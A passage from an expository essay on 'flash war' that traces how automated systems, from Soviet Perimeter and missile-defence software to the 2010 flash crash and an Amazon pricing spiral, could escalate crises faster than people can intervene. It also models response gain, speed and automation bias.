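A conventional war can also create a nuclear first-strike fear that did not exist when it began. Barry Posen, a political scientist, explained how in a 1982 article about NATO's northern flank and in his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). In a war with the Soviet Union, the US Navy planned to send attack submarines into the Barents Sea, where Soviet missile submarines patrolled. NATO air forces planned to destroy Soviet radars to clear a path for their bombers, but the Soviet Union would also have needed those radars to detect a nuclear attack. Each operation had a sound conventional purpose, but together they could have looked to Soviet leaders like the start of a campaign to disarm them.

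Suppose B has ten missile submarines and believes it needs three to deter A. If A sinks one every three days, perhaps because its crews cannot distinguish them from other submarines, B will be down to three in three weeks. B's leaders may accept that A has no plans for a nuclear strike and still decide that they must threaten to use their nuclear weapons, or use them, before then. Posen thought A's leaders might not notice this, because armed forces prefer offensive operations, civilians seldom know the details, and the confusion of war makes it hard to tell what has been hit.

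The war in Ukraine has tested a mild version of Posen's argument. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and long-range bombers at several bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its silos and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The argument applies more strongly when the losses are large and the attacker has nuclear weapons.

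### The stability-instability paradox

Secure nuclear forces reduce the danger that Posen described, but they may make conventional war more likely. If neither side can gain from a nuclear first strike, each may feel safe enough to fight without nuclear weapons. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart made this argument in 1956, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it in 1965. The argument became known as the stability-instability paradox.

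*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), models the argument as a game. Two states decide in turn whether to start a conventional war, and if either does, both decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons. If one side could nearly disarm the other, fear of a first strike would push both to launch once fighting began. Both can foresee this, so neither starts a conventional war. If both sides' nuclear forces can survive an attack, that reason for restraint disappears.

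They then examined pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992, which had 46 military disputes with each other. A dispute was more than ten times as likely when both states could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland as when only one could. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because there were few disputes and few pairs of states, and many of the disputes involved only threats or displays of force. The comparison also rests on whether a state could reach its enemy's homeland, which is different from whether it was open to a disarming strike.

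Kroenig and Trager also acknowledge that a frightening nuclear balance can have the opposite effect and encourage conventional conflict. If nuclear war might break out by chance as fighting escalates, a strong state may hold back, and a weaker one may take advantage of that restraint.

If the paradox holds, secure forces could increase the overall danger even while making each crisis safer, because there would be more crises. If they halved the risk in each of the 50 crises imagined earlier but tripled the number of crises, the combined risk would rise from about 40 per cent to about 53 per cent.

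### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants used, and the two countries fought with jets, missiles and large numbers of drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

The paradox fits this case, because both countries have nuclear weapons that the other could not expect to destroy completely, and both evidently believed they could fight a limited war without using them. The opposite argument also fits part of the story. Pakistan needs the threat of nuclear escalation because its conventional forces are weaker, and Indian officials have long complained that it shelters militants behind that threat. Since 2016 India has responded to major attacks with strikes, each time going further, so the threat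 seems to be losing its effect.

India gave up a conventional first-strike advantage on the opening night, 7 May. It hit the alleged militant sites but left Pakistan's air defences alone, to show that it did not want a wider war. Pakistan then shot down several Indian jets, though the two governments dispute the number. India's defence attaché in Indonesia later linked the losses to political orders not to attack military targets, and the Indian embassy said the press had taken his remarks out of context. Over the next three days India attacked radars and then air bases. Its initial restraint is the kind of political choice Reiter described. But it put Indian jets at greater risk, and in the next crisis Indian commanders will have a strong argument for destroying the air defences first.

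Posen's mechanism also appeared, at least in outline. On 10 May India hit Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in making India look reckless, and no public evidence shows that either side prepared to use nuclear weapons. Still, no leader could have made a considered decision in that time, and Pakistan was safe mainly because it did not have to decide before the missile landed.

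### Missile strikes in a war over Taiwan

In a war over Taiwan, American aircraft would depend on a few bases in Japan and on Guam, all within range of Chinese missiles. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and colleagues, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports on 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion. The United States and Japan usually lost hundreds of aircraft, about nine in ten of them on the ground. *Cratering Effects* (Grieco and colleagues, 2024), from the Stimson Center, estimates that missiles could stop American fighters from using runways in Japan for about the first 12 days of a war.

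These bases resemble Egypt's in 1967. In *Concrete Sky* (2025), Timothy Walton and Thomas Shugart count more than 3,000 aircraft shelters at Chinese airfields, more than double the total a decade earlier. The United States added only a few dozen near Taiwan in that time, two of them hardened. Walton and Shugart warn that this imbalance gives China an incentive to strike first.

The incentive is weaker than it looks from the missile calculations, because an attack on American bases would bring the United States, and probably Japan, into a war the United States might otherwise have stayed out of. Striking first makes sense for China only if its leaders are already fairly sure that the Americans will fight. Signals meant to deter an invasion, such as sending more aircraft to Japan, could make China's leaders more certain of this and give them more targets.

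The United States also has a reason to strike early, because any launcher it destroys can no longer fire at American runways. Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) applied Posen's argument to this problem and found that an American campaign against China's conventional missiles and submarines could also threaten its nuclear forces, because the conventional and nuclear forces share bases and command systems. The DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

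China's nuclear force is much larger than when Talmadge wrote, so American conventional attacks would have to last longer before China's leaders feared losing it. By the logic of the paradox, the larger force may also make them more willing to risk a conventional war. More shelters and repair crews at American bases would reduce what China could gain from an opening attack without threatening any Chinese missile. A plan to destroy China's missile launchers in the first hours would also protect those bases, but it would give Chinese commanders a reason to fire first.

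## Where did the idea of a flash war come from?

The phrase "flash war" is little more than ten years old, but the worry behind it dates from around 1960, when missiles were cutting the warning time for a nuclear attack from hours to minutes. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because it works faster than they do. For example, a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even though the car has brakes.

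Also in 1960, Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, described a "doomsday machine" in *On Thermonuclear War*. He supposed that for perhaps $10 billion the United States could bury a device capable of killing everyone on earth and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the country. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions, the computer would set the device off. Such a machine would score a perfect 1 on Kent's index, because both sides would lose everything no matter who struck first.

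Kahn used the doomsday machine to show that a deterrent can be too automatic, and he did not want anyone to build one. A single failure would kill everybody, with no chance for a person to intervene. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the machine has another flaw. It deters nobody because the Soviet government has built it but not yet told anyone.

### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles fired from submarines or from West Germany could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993, and from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear communications.

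In their accounts, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. If they gave the order, rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads would fly over the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

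Perimeter automated the search for evidence, the transfer of authority and the sending of orders, but left the decision to people. Yarynich said that Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic version, known as the Dead Hand, and rejected it. Some Russian accounts suggest that the system could act with less human involvement than he described, but nobody outside the Russian military can check this. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

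Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader with an uncertain report of incoming missiles could switch it on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the report was true. That would ease the pressure to launch on warning, and his view fits Podvig's evidence that Soviet procedure was to wait for explosions. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, as in the film, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones.

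Kahn's machine and Perimeter both respond to an attack once, rather than exchanging repeated responses with an opposing machine. The superpowers came closer to that kind of exchange when they considered putting weapons in space.

### Missile defence without the president

The defences that Reagan proposed in 1983 would have worked best against missiles whose engines were still burning, before they released their warheads and decoys. Soviet missiles burned for about three to five minutes, and engineers expected that newer ones could finish in about one minute. A defence would have had to detect the launch, confirm it and start shooting within that time.

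At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials acknowledged that computers might have to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he certainly hadn't.

Supporters of the programme could argue that a defence that fired at a false alarm would kill nobody, but a weapon that can hit a rising missile can probably also hit a satellite, including one that warns of attack. If both superpowers had put such weapons in orbit, each could have destroyed the other's weapons within seconds. The side that fired first would have kept its defences and left the enemy with none, so each side would have had a strong reason to make its computers fire quickly.

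The dispute was also about software. David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, resigned from the programme's computing panel in 1985. He argued that nobody could trust the programs because nobody could test them in a real nuclear attack or know in advance what the enemy would do to confuse them. Programmers had fixed faults between battles in ordinary wars, but he argued that this war would be over before they could find any. Other members of the panel thought that a looser design, in which each group of weapons worked largely by itself, could tolerate faults.

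In 1987 Congress barred federal agencies by law from developing command systems that would let missile defences fire at rising missiles without a human decision. The United States never built the orbital weapons, so the dispute over their software ended without a test.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The most influential example of machines escalating against each other came from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in a joint report released that September, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

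Prices had been falling all day because of fears about Greek government debt, and fewer traders than usual were willing to buy. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars, and the company was selling them to protect itself against further falls. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

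At that rate, the program would finish once the whole market had traded about 833,000 contracts. That would take nearly an hour and a half at 10,000 contracts a minute, but only about 20 minutes at 42,000. The program's designers presumably assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts. These firms prefer not to hold many at once, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. Passing the same contracts back and forth increased trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

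| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The E-Mini falls about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The same firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price then starts to recover. |
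| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is nearly 1,000 points down on the day, a fall of about 9 per cent. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again. |

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the halt. It kept selling during the recovery and finished at about 2:51.

Trading in individual shares also broke down. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved unusually fast, so that staff could check what was wrong. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

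### Who or what caused it?

CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, objected the day after the findings came out. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's 5.7 million, and less than 9 per cent of trading while the fund was selling. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program designed to keep to 9 per cent of trading will do so however much it disturbs the market. Still, other traders accounted for more than nine-tenths of the volume, so the fund's program cannot be the whole explanation.

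In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many more people wanted to sell. A senior CFTC official said this conduct was at least significantly responsible for an imbalance that helped cause the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. But he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall, so he may have weakened the market without setting off the collapse. In his 2016 report, Scharre thought that several causes had probably combined, as they often do in what Perrow called normal accidents.

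If the crash was purely an accident, it shows that automated systems can harm everyone without anyone intending it. If Sarao helped to cause it, it also shows that a person who understands how rival programs react can exploit them. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. It requires no access to the rival's computers, and an army's opponents would have much stronger reasons to try it than an individual trader.

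### What circuit breakers do

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. American exchanges had adopted market-wide breakers after a crash in 1987, but these were not triggered on 6 May. The first threshold was a fall of about 10 per cent, and under the rules of the time even a fall that large would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon.

The five-second halt on the futures exchange was enough because it broke the loop. During the halt, the high-frequency firms could not pass contracts around, the fund's program had no new trading to respond to, and buyers had time to notice that the price was far too low.

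Regulators then added breakers for individual shares, and later replaced them with moving limits on trading prices. They also tightened the market-wide rules. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The 7 per cent threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

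These rules have not ended sudden crashes. Scharre notes that circuit breakers for individual stocks tripped a few times on an average day, and more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. The breakers limit how far a price can fall before people can look into it.

### The earliest known use of the phrase

The earliest use found so far of "flash war" to mean machines escalating a conflict is in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay in Defense One, though someone may well have used the term before. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes the essay to Alexander Velez-Green and dates it 12 April 2015. Velez-Green was then a research intern at CNAS and was writing for diplomats about to meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons.

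Velez-Green's essay compares the 2010 crash with Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Petrov had time to doubt his computer, while the trading programs interacted too quickly for anyone to interrupt them. Velez-Green feared that autonomous weapons would remove people from decisions about escalation in the same way, and thought the danger was greatest in cyberspace. The essay, published nine days before prosecutors announced the charges against Sarao, attributes the crash to an unintended interaction between trading programs.

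In April 2011, Amazon listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, for $23,698,655.93. Two booksellers were setting their prices by formula. The first charged 0.9983 times the second's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the second charged 1.27059 times the first's. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, guessed that the second seller did not have the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order.

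After both sellers have changed their prices once, the price has multiplied by

0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.2684,

an increase of about 27 per cent a round. Suppose the dearer copy starts at 35 dollars, close to the price of the cheapest used copies. It costs 377 dollars after 10 rounds, about 44,000 after 30 and 5.1 million after 50. It passes 23 million dollars in the fifty-seventh round.

The real prices followed the same rule. When a colleague of Eisen's first found the listing, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. The other seller's formula would have priced its copy at about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would have raised that to $23.7 million, almost exactly the recorded peak.

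The price soared even though one seller was always trying to undercut the other. As in Schelling's model of nervous warning systems, the outcome depended on the product of the two responses, so neither seller could have predicted it from its own formula alone. If the other seller had charged 1.001 times the undercutter's price, the product would have been slightly below 1 and the price would have drifted down.

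The price spiralled even though the loop completed only about one round a day. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* describes pauses of several hours between one seller's change and the other's. Starting from 35 dollars, the price would have taken about two months to peak, and either seller could have stopped the loop at any point by looking at the price. At one round per millisecond, the same 57 rounds would raise the price just as much in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to notice and stop it.

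*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that the cheaper seller noticed the price on the day it peaked. Eisen records that this seller cut its price to $106.23 and that the other seller's price soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. A person had corrected the first price, but the other seller's formula was still running.

### From conference notes to AI risk

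People who worked on autonomous weapons had discussed the danger before it was called flash war. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on such weapons. Scharre's *Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference* (March 2014) reported a concern that two nations' autonomous systems might interact and start an accidental or uncontrollable war, even if both nations had intended them only for defence. Many participants thought this was serious but spent most of their time on law and ethics. Scharre observed that a weapon could be neither illegal nor unethical and still be "stupid" if it started a war by accident.

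His 2016 report developed the comparison with the stock market. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* also used trading algorithms to warn how a crisis might turn into a war. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, drew on Cold War lessons because, they wrote, few people had systematically studied how autonomous weapons would affect stability between states.

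Scharre then did more than anyone to make the phrase familiar. He used it as the title of Part IV of his book *Army of None* (2018). In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (CNAS, 2018), an article for *Foreign Policy*, he wrote that flash crashes were bad enough and that a flash war would be "downright disastrous". The looser meaning appeared almost at once, in November 2018, when Price, Walker and Wiley used the phrase for their fictional war between the United States and China.

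In the 2020s, writers on the long-term dangers of AI added flash war to a list of ways AI might cause a disaster without being more intelligent than people or having goals of its own. The surveys of AI's impacts and catastrophic risks cited earlier both include a version of the idea.

Scharre repeated the market comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation focused on global problems. He also discussed "hyperwar" and the "battlefield singularity", some Chinese scholars' term for a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to direct. Both terms describe a way of fighting that an army might adopt on purpose and that might take decades to arrive. A flash war could happen sooner and on a smaller scale, wherever two automated systems met and reacted to each other.

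### How good is the comparison with markets?

The comparison between flash crashes and flash wars is strongest in explaining why interactions between algorithms are hard to foresee, since armies have even better reasons than trading firms to hide their algorithms from each other. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash mostly did what their owners had asked, and so did the booksellers' pricing formulas.

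Competition for speed also carries over from markets to war. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each purchase will lose to one that does not. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre recalled Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors used machines that made worse decisions, but faster. Trading firms responded to faster competitors by speeding up. An army might choose differently, because its mistakes can start a war rather than just lose money, but it would face similar pressure.

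The exchange that halted the E-Mini also had authority over every trader, and its computers could stop them all at once. No one has that power over two armies. An army that paused its own weapons would be exposed if the enemy kept firing, while a trading firm that switches off its computers usually loses only the chance of a profit. Armies would have to design their own limits or agree on them with their enemies beforehand.

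The exchanges also undid some of the damage by cancelling the worst trades, and buyers returned within minutes because a company whose shares had sold for one cent was still worth as much as it had been at lunchtime. If a flash war sank a ship, nobody could reverse the loss. Even if both sides later agreed that their machines had made a mistake, each government would have to explain the deaths to its public, and some people would demand revenge.

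Physical limits also make the comparison less frightening, because weapons have to travel and they run out, whereas a price can keep rising by 27 per cent a round indefinitely. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones fights another swarm, losing one drone in the first exchange and 27 per cent more in each exchange than in the one before. It will have none left after about 14 exchanges. If each exchange takes 20 seconds, the fight will last nearly five minutes, which is long enough for someone to notice it, though perhaps not to understand what is happening.

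Scharre has accepted much of this objection. When he presented his book at the Carnegie Council, he said that a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible" (Scharre 2018). He imagined robots on both sides of an incident like the one in 2016, when a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. One robot might grab the other and get shot for it, but this would happen slowly enough for people to begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace, where programs can affect each other in milliseconds.

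That leaves physical fights that a person can watch but may not have time to stop. Weapons already close to their targets, such as those on two warships a few miles apart or drones on both sides of a border, can reach them very quickly. A long-range missile takes half an hour to arrive but cannot be called back, so if a machine launched one by mistake, the launch would be irreversible within a second.

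## When would machine speed make a crisis more dangerous?

In the booksellers' price spiral, whether the price grew depended on the size of each response, and speed determined how far it rose before someone checked. The same two effects appear when automated weapons return each other's fire, and a hypothetical model can separate them.

### Gain and speed

Suppose A and B both have weapons that return fire automatically. Each side responds to an attack after one second with an attack *g* times as large, where *g* is the response gain. A person needs 30 seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. By then the two sides have responded 30 times, and the last attack is *g*³⁰ times the size of the first.

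With a gain of 1.5, the last attack is about 190,000 times as large as the first. With a gain of 0.8, the last attack is about a thousandth the size of the first, and all the attacks together add up to no more than five times the first, however long the exchange lasts.

If a person needs *T* seconds to intervene and each answer takes *t* seconds, the attacks grow by a factor of

*g*^(*T*/*t*).

The table shows this factor when *T* is 30 seconds.

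| Time per answer | Gain of 1.5 | Gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 seconds | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | 440 | 0.04 |
| 1 second | 190,000 | 0.001 |

In this model, fast weapons are dangerous only if each side tends to hit back harder than it was hit, meaning the gain is above 1. Doubling the speed then squares the factor by which the exchange grows in a given time. If the gain is below 1, extra speed just ends the exchange sooner.

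A real exchange ends when the weapons run out. If each side has 10,000 drones and A starts by sending ten, a gain of 1.5 uses up both fleets in about 17 seconds, 13 seconds before the person who could have stopped the exchange arrives. The damage is limited by the forces that commanders have connected to the automatic rule, which might be a few guns at a border post or most of a country's cyber forces.

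The two sides can have different gains. Suppose B answers every attack with one twice as large, while A answers with one only 0.4 times as large. Each pair of answers multiplies the size of the attacks by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so the exchange dies out. One side can therefore end the exchange by itself, but it suffers more damage than the other. If B fired first, A would suffer two and a half times as much damage as B. Few commanders would choose such a setting unless they feared a wider war more than losing the skirmish.

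### Two cyber defences that strike back

Velez-Green's 2015 essay in Defense One describes an exchange of this kind. Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, A's defences do the same in return, and the attacks multiply. Their volume might cross a preset limit that lets the software retaliate against new networks. The exchange could also spread without such a limit, as other networks come online to replace those knocked out.

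A preset limit can make the gain change with the size of the attack. Suppose both systems have a gain of 0.8 when an attack affects fewer than 100 computers and 1.5 when it affects more. An intrusion into 90 computers would die out, but one into 110 would grow. Engineers who tested the systems with small intrusions would see every exchange die out and might conclude that the systems were safe.

Even if people noticed the exchange early, they might not dare to stop it. The essay compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. The side that stops striking back first is exposed if the other continues. This problem is worse in the essay than in the simple model, where one side could end the exchange by holding fire because the other side's weapons would have no attack to respond to. In the essay,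 A broke in to steal something and could use B's pause to steal more.

According to the essay, striking back in this way was not American policy, was not expected to become policy, and would be extremely hard to do. But officials were already more willing to give machines authority in cyberspace than elsewhere. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare".

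### Less time to check

The model leaves out fear, which can start a war before any weapon has fired. In the 2020 RAND commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, the defence researcher Burgess Laird argues that a state facing autonomous weapons would fear a sudden, powerful attack, have less time for major decisions, and feel pressure to strike first.

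Having less time can change the estimate leaders act on. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, one alarm raised the estimated chance of an attack to 91 per cent, and a second sensor that detected nothing brought it back to 9 per cent. Suppose the government expects to lose less by striking first if it puts the chance above 60 per cent. It will wait if it has time to consult the second sensor and attack if it doesn't, even though the weapons and the available evidence are the same in both cases.

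Faster software does not make missiles fly faster, however, so the loss of time is greatest in cyberspace and between forces that are close together. This loss of time could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. RAND's commentary describes a hypothetical war in the Baltic region in about 2030, in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same kinds of networks, so Russian leaders might think that NATO was trying to disarm them. Posen described this danger for submarines, which an enemy might sink one by one over several weeks. If swarms could do comparable damage in a day, leaders would have only a day to work out what the enemy intended.

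The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) expects rushed decisions to be most dangerous where a country keeps nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do. China and India have usually stored warheads apart from their missiles, which gives them more time to discover a mistake. China will lose some of that protection if it completes its move toward launch on warning.

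AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but that machine speed, miscalculation and arms races could all make people more likely to choose war.

### A reward for moving first

Altmann and Sauer think swarms would also make a surprise attack more attractive. The weapons would be cheap, spare the attacker's soldiers, and be hard to stop because they could come from many directions at once. These advantages lower F in Schelling's problem, the attacker's loss if it strikes first, so a government would need less certainty of an enemy attack before striking.

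The argument is weaker if S, the loss from being struck first, also falls. When two fleets of machines fight far from any city, the side struck first also loses fewer people. If F and S both fall by half, the threshold stays the same. Swarms are most destabilising when they can hit vital targets, such as command posts or nuclear forces, but only if they strike first.

Fast reactions can reduce the advantage of surprise. If B's drones can take off within a second of detecting A's attack, A will hit empty launchers. This is launch on warning on a smaller scale, and it has the same weakness, which is that a false alarm can trigger an attack. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms close together in a political crisis, where the software has a split second to dodge or fire back before its weapons are destroyed. They suggest that a glint of sunlight, mistaken for the flame of a rocket, could start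 the shooting. Sunlight probably also caused the alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983, but he had about ten minutes to consider it.

The harm from such a false alarm depends on the gain. A mistaken shot can start a battle if the gain is above 1, but if it is well below 1, both sides lose only a few drones. Fast reactions are therefore safer when a government sets its weapons to answer with less force than they receive.

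Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation loop between machines would not happen if only one side had autonomous weapons, because the other would respond at human speed. But the weaker side's leaders could still escalate the crisis. RAND's commentary warns that a state that fears losing at machine speed might widen the war, possibly by using nuclear weapons.

### Rules that nobody can test together

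In the model, both sides' gains are known, but in a real crisis A might not know B's gain and might not fully know its own. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, uses the board game Go to explain why. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best human player in 2017. When DeepMind published games that AlphaGo had played against itself, experts described the moves as coming "from an alternate dimension". A weapon that learned in a similar way might settle on a plan to fire first that its own commanders had never considered.

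Engineers could make a weapon more predictable, but Leys points out that a perfectly predictable weapon is easier for an adaptable enemy to beat. He also doubts that experience will solve the problem, because each side will keep replacing its systems to stay ahead, and lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next.

This uncertainty adds to *e*, the chance in the earlier hidden-thresholds example that a side will attack regardless of what its leaders want. Both governments could safely wait when *e* was 0.19, but at 0.21 their fears grew until both attacked. If *e* was already 0.19, machines that might misfire could start a war by adding two percentage points. If *e* started at 0.05, even the most nervous peaceful government would still wait after the same increase. The risk from unpredictable weapons therefore depends heavily on how frightened the two sides already are.

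Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon could attack friendly troops faster than anyone could stop it, which gives commanders an incentive to keep people involved. That incentive is strongest in peacetime and weakens when commanders believe that a slower weapon will lose.

### Restraint that the other side misses

Governments often try to end a crisis by scaling back military action, for example by pulling ships back or reducing the number of attacks, hoping that the enemy will see this as an offer to talk. RAND's commentary warns that weapons programmed to exploit every opening might respond by attacking harder. They might also treat a display of resolve as preparation for an immediate attack.

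The response-gain model assumes that a smaller attack brings a smaller response. That assumption fails for a weapon that exploits weakness, because holding back may draw more fire. Even if the weapons respond in proportion, events may move too fast for diplomats to exchange messages or work out a compromise. Neither government can then lower the other's estimate of the chance of attack, even if both want to.

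Leys describes a related problem in a fictional war between the United States and China. The United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they encounter in the South China Sea. Each country then destroys much of the other's satellite network, and two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire. One submersible, out of contact and still operating under its original orders, then sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

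Leys draws on Schelling's argument that a threat works only with a believable promise to stop if the other side complies. The Americans in this story cannot make that promise because nobody can recall the submersible. It sinks the cruiser weeks after receiving its orders, so speed does not cause the problem.

### When people follow the machine

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the software. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reviews flight-simulator experiments in which people had a good but imperfect automated aid. Participants tended to miss problems the aid did not point out, and to follow the aid even when their training suggested it was wrong. This tendency, known as automation bias, also contributed to American Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

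This bias makes false alarms more likely to lead to action. Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms over ten years, and officers catch 99 of them. If a long run of good performance makes the officers trust the system more, so that they catch only 90, ten false alarms will get through instead of one, even though the equipment is just as reliable as before.

The wording of an alarm can also matter. Petrov's screen displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", though the satellite had detected only flashes of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reporting a flash would have encouraged less blind trust. The officer would then have needed time to work out what the flash meant. People can also distrust machines too much. In other experiments, people lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm that made a mistake than in a person who did.

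A slower example of automation bias comes from the Soviet Union. The KGB, its main intelligence service, built a computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The program compared the strength of the two superpowers and was meant to show Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, so the program's results seemed to confirm them. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders trained as engineers may have found its numbers especially convincing. In November 1983, Soviet leaders allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise, because they feared it was cover for a real attack.

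VRYAN could raise Soviet leaders' estimate of an American attack without any new evidence of one. This happened over years, so automation bias does not require machine speed. Speed makes the bias harder to correct because people have less time to check where a number came from.

The fictional 2024 war in Price and colleagues' essay combines this bias with a shortage of time. The American system was trained partly by competing against copies of itself, and the government put it into service before testing was complete. Twelve minutes after the collision at sea, it reported more Chinese cyber intrusions, satellites changing orbit and a surge of electricity at sites with long-range guns. The Chinese system had started some of these preparations itself. It then detected an increase in communications between American headquarters, as officials discussed what to do, and reported that to Beijing.

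Each response in this story was larger than the one before, so the gain in the model was above 1. This happened because leaders approved what the software recommended. Their approval slowed the exchange but didn't reduce the gain. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to ask whether the other side's preparations were also a reaction.

At least one recommendation in the story rested on an accurate forecast. When Chinese missiles were 73 seconds from the Philippines, the American system advised a limited nuclear strike and correctly predicted that China would reply in kind but spare the American mainland. Millions of people died. Afterwards nobody could fully reconstruct how either system had reached its conclusions. Because the ending is invented, it is not evidence of how likely such a war is.

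Price and colleagues compare military decisions with investment. The Man Group, a large hedge fund, at first isolated an AI trading system because its engineers could not explain its trades. After tests showed steady profits, the fund came to use such systems in managing more than $12 billion, although the trades were still hard to explain. An army might also learn to trust software through years of good results, but most of those results would come from peacetime. Nobody has data from a real nuclear first strike to test a system meant to predict one.

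### How automation could calm a crisis

Faster machines can also give people more time. In November 1979, American officers took nearly six minutes to reject a false alarm. If software could have gathered and compared the same evidence in two minutes, the president would have gained about four minutes in a real emergency. The benefit depends on whether governments use those minutes to think or decide that the whole process should finish four minutes sooner.

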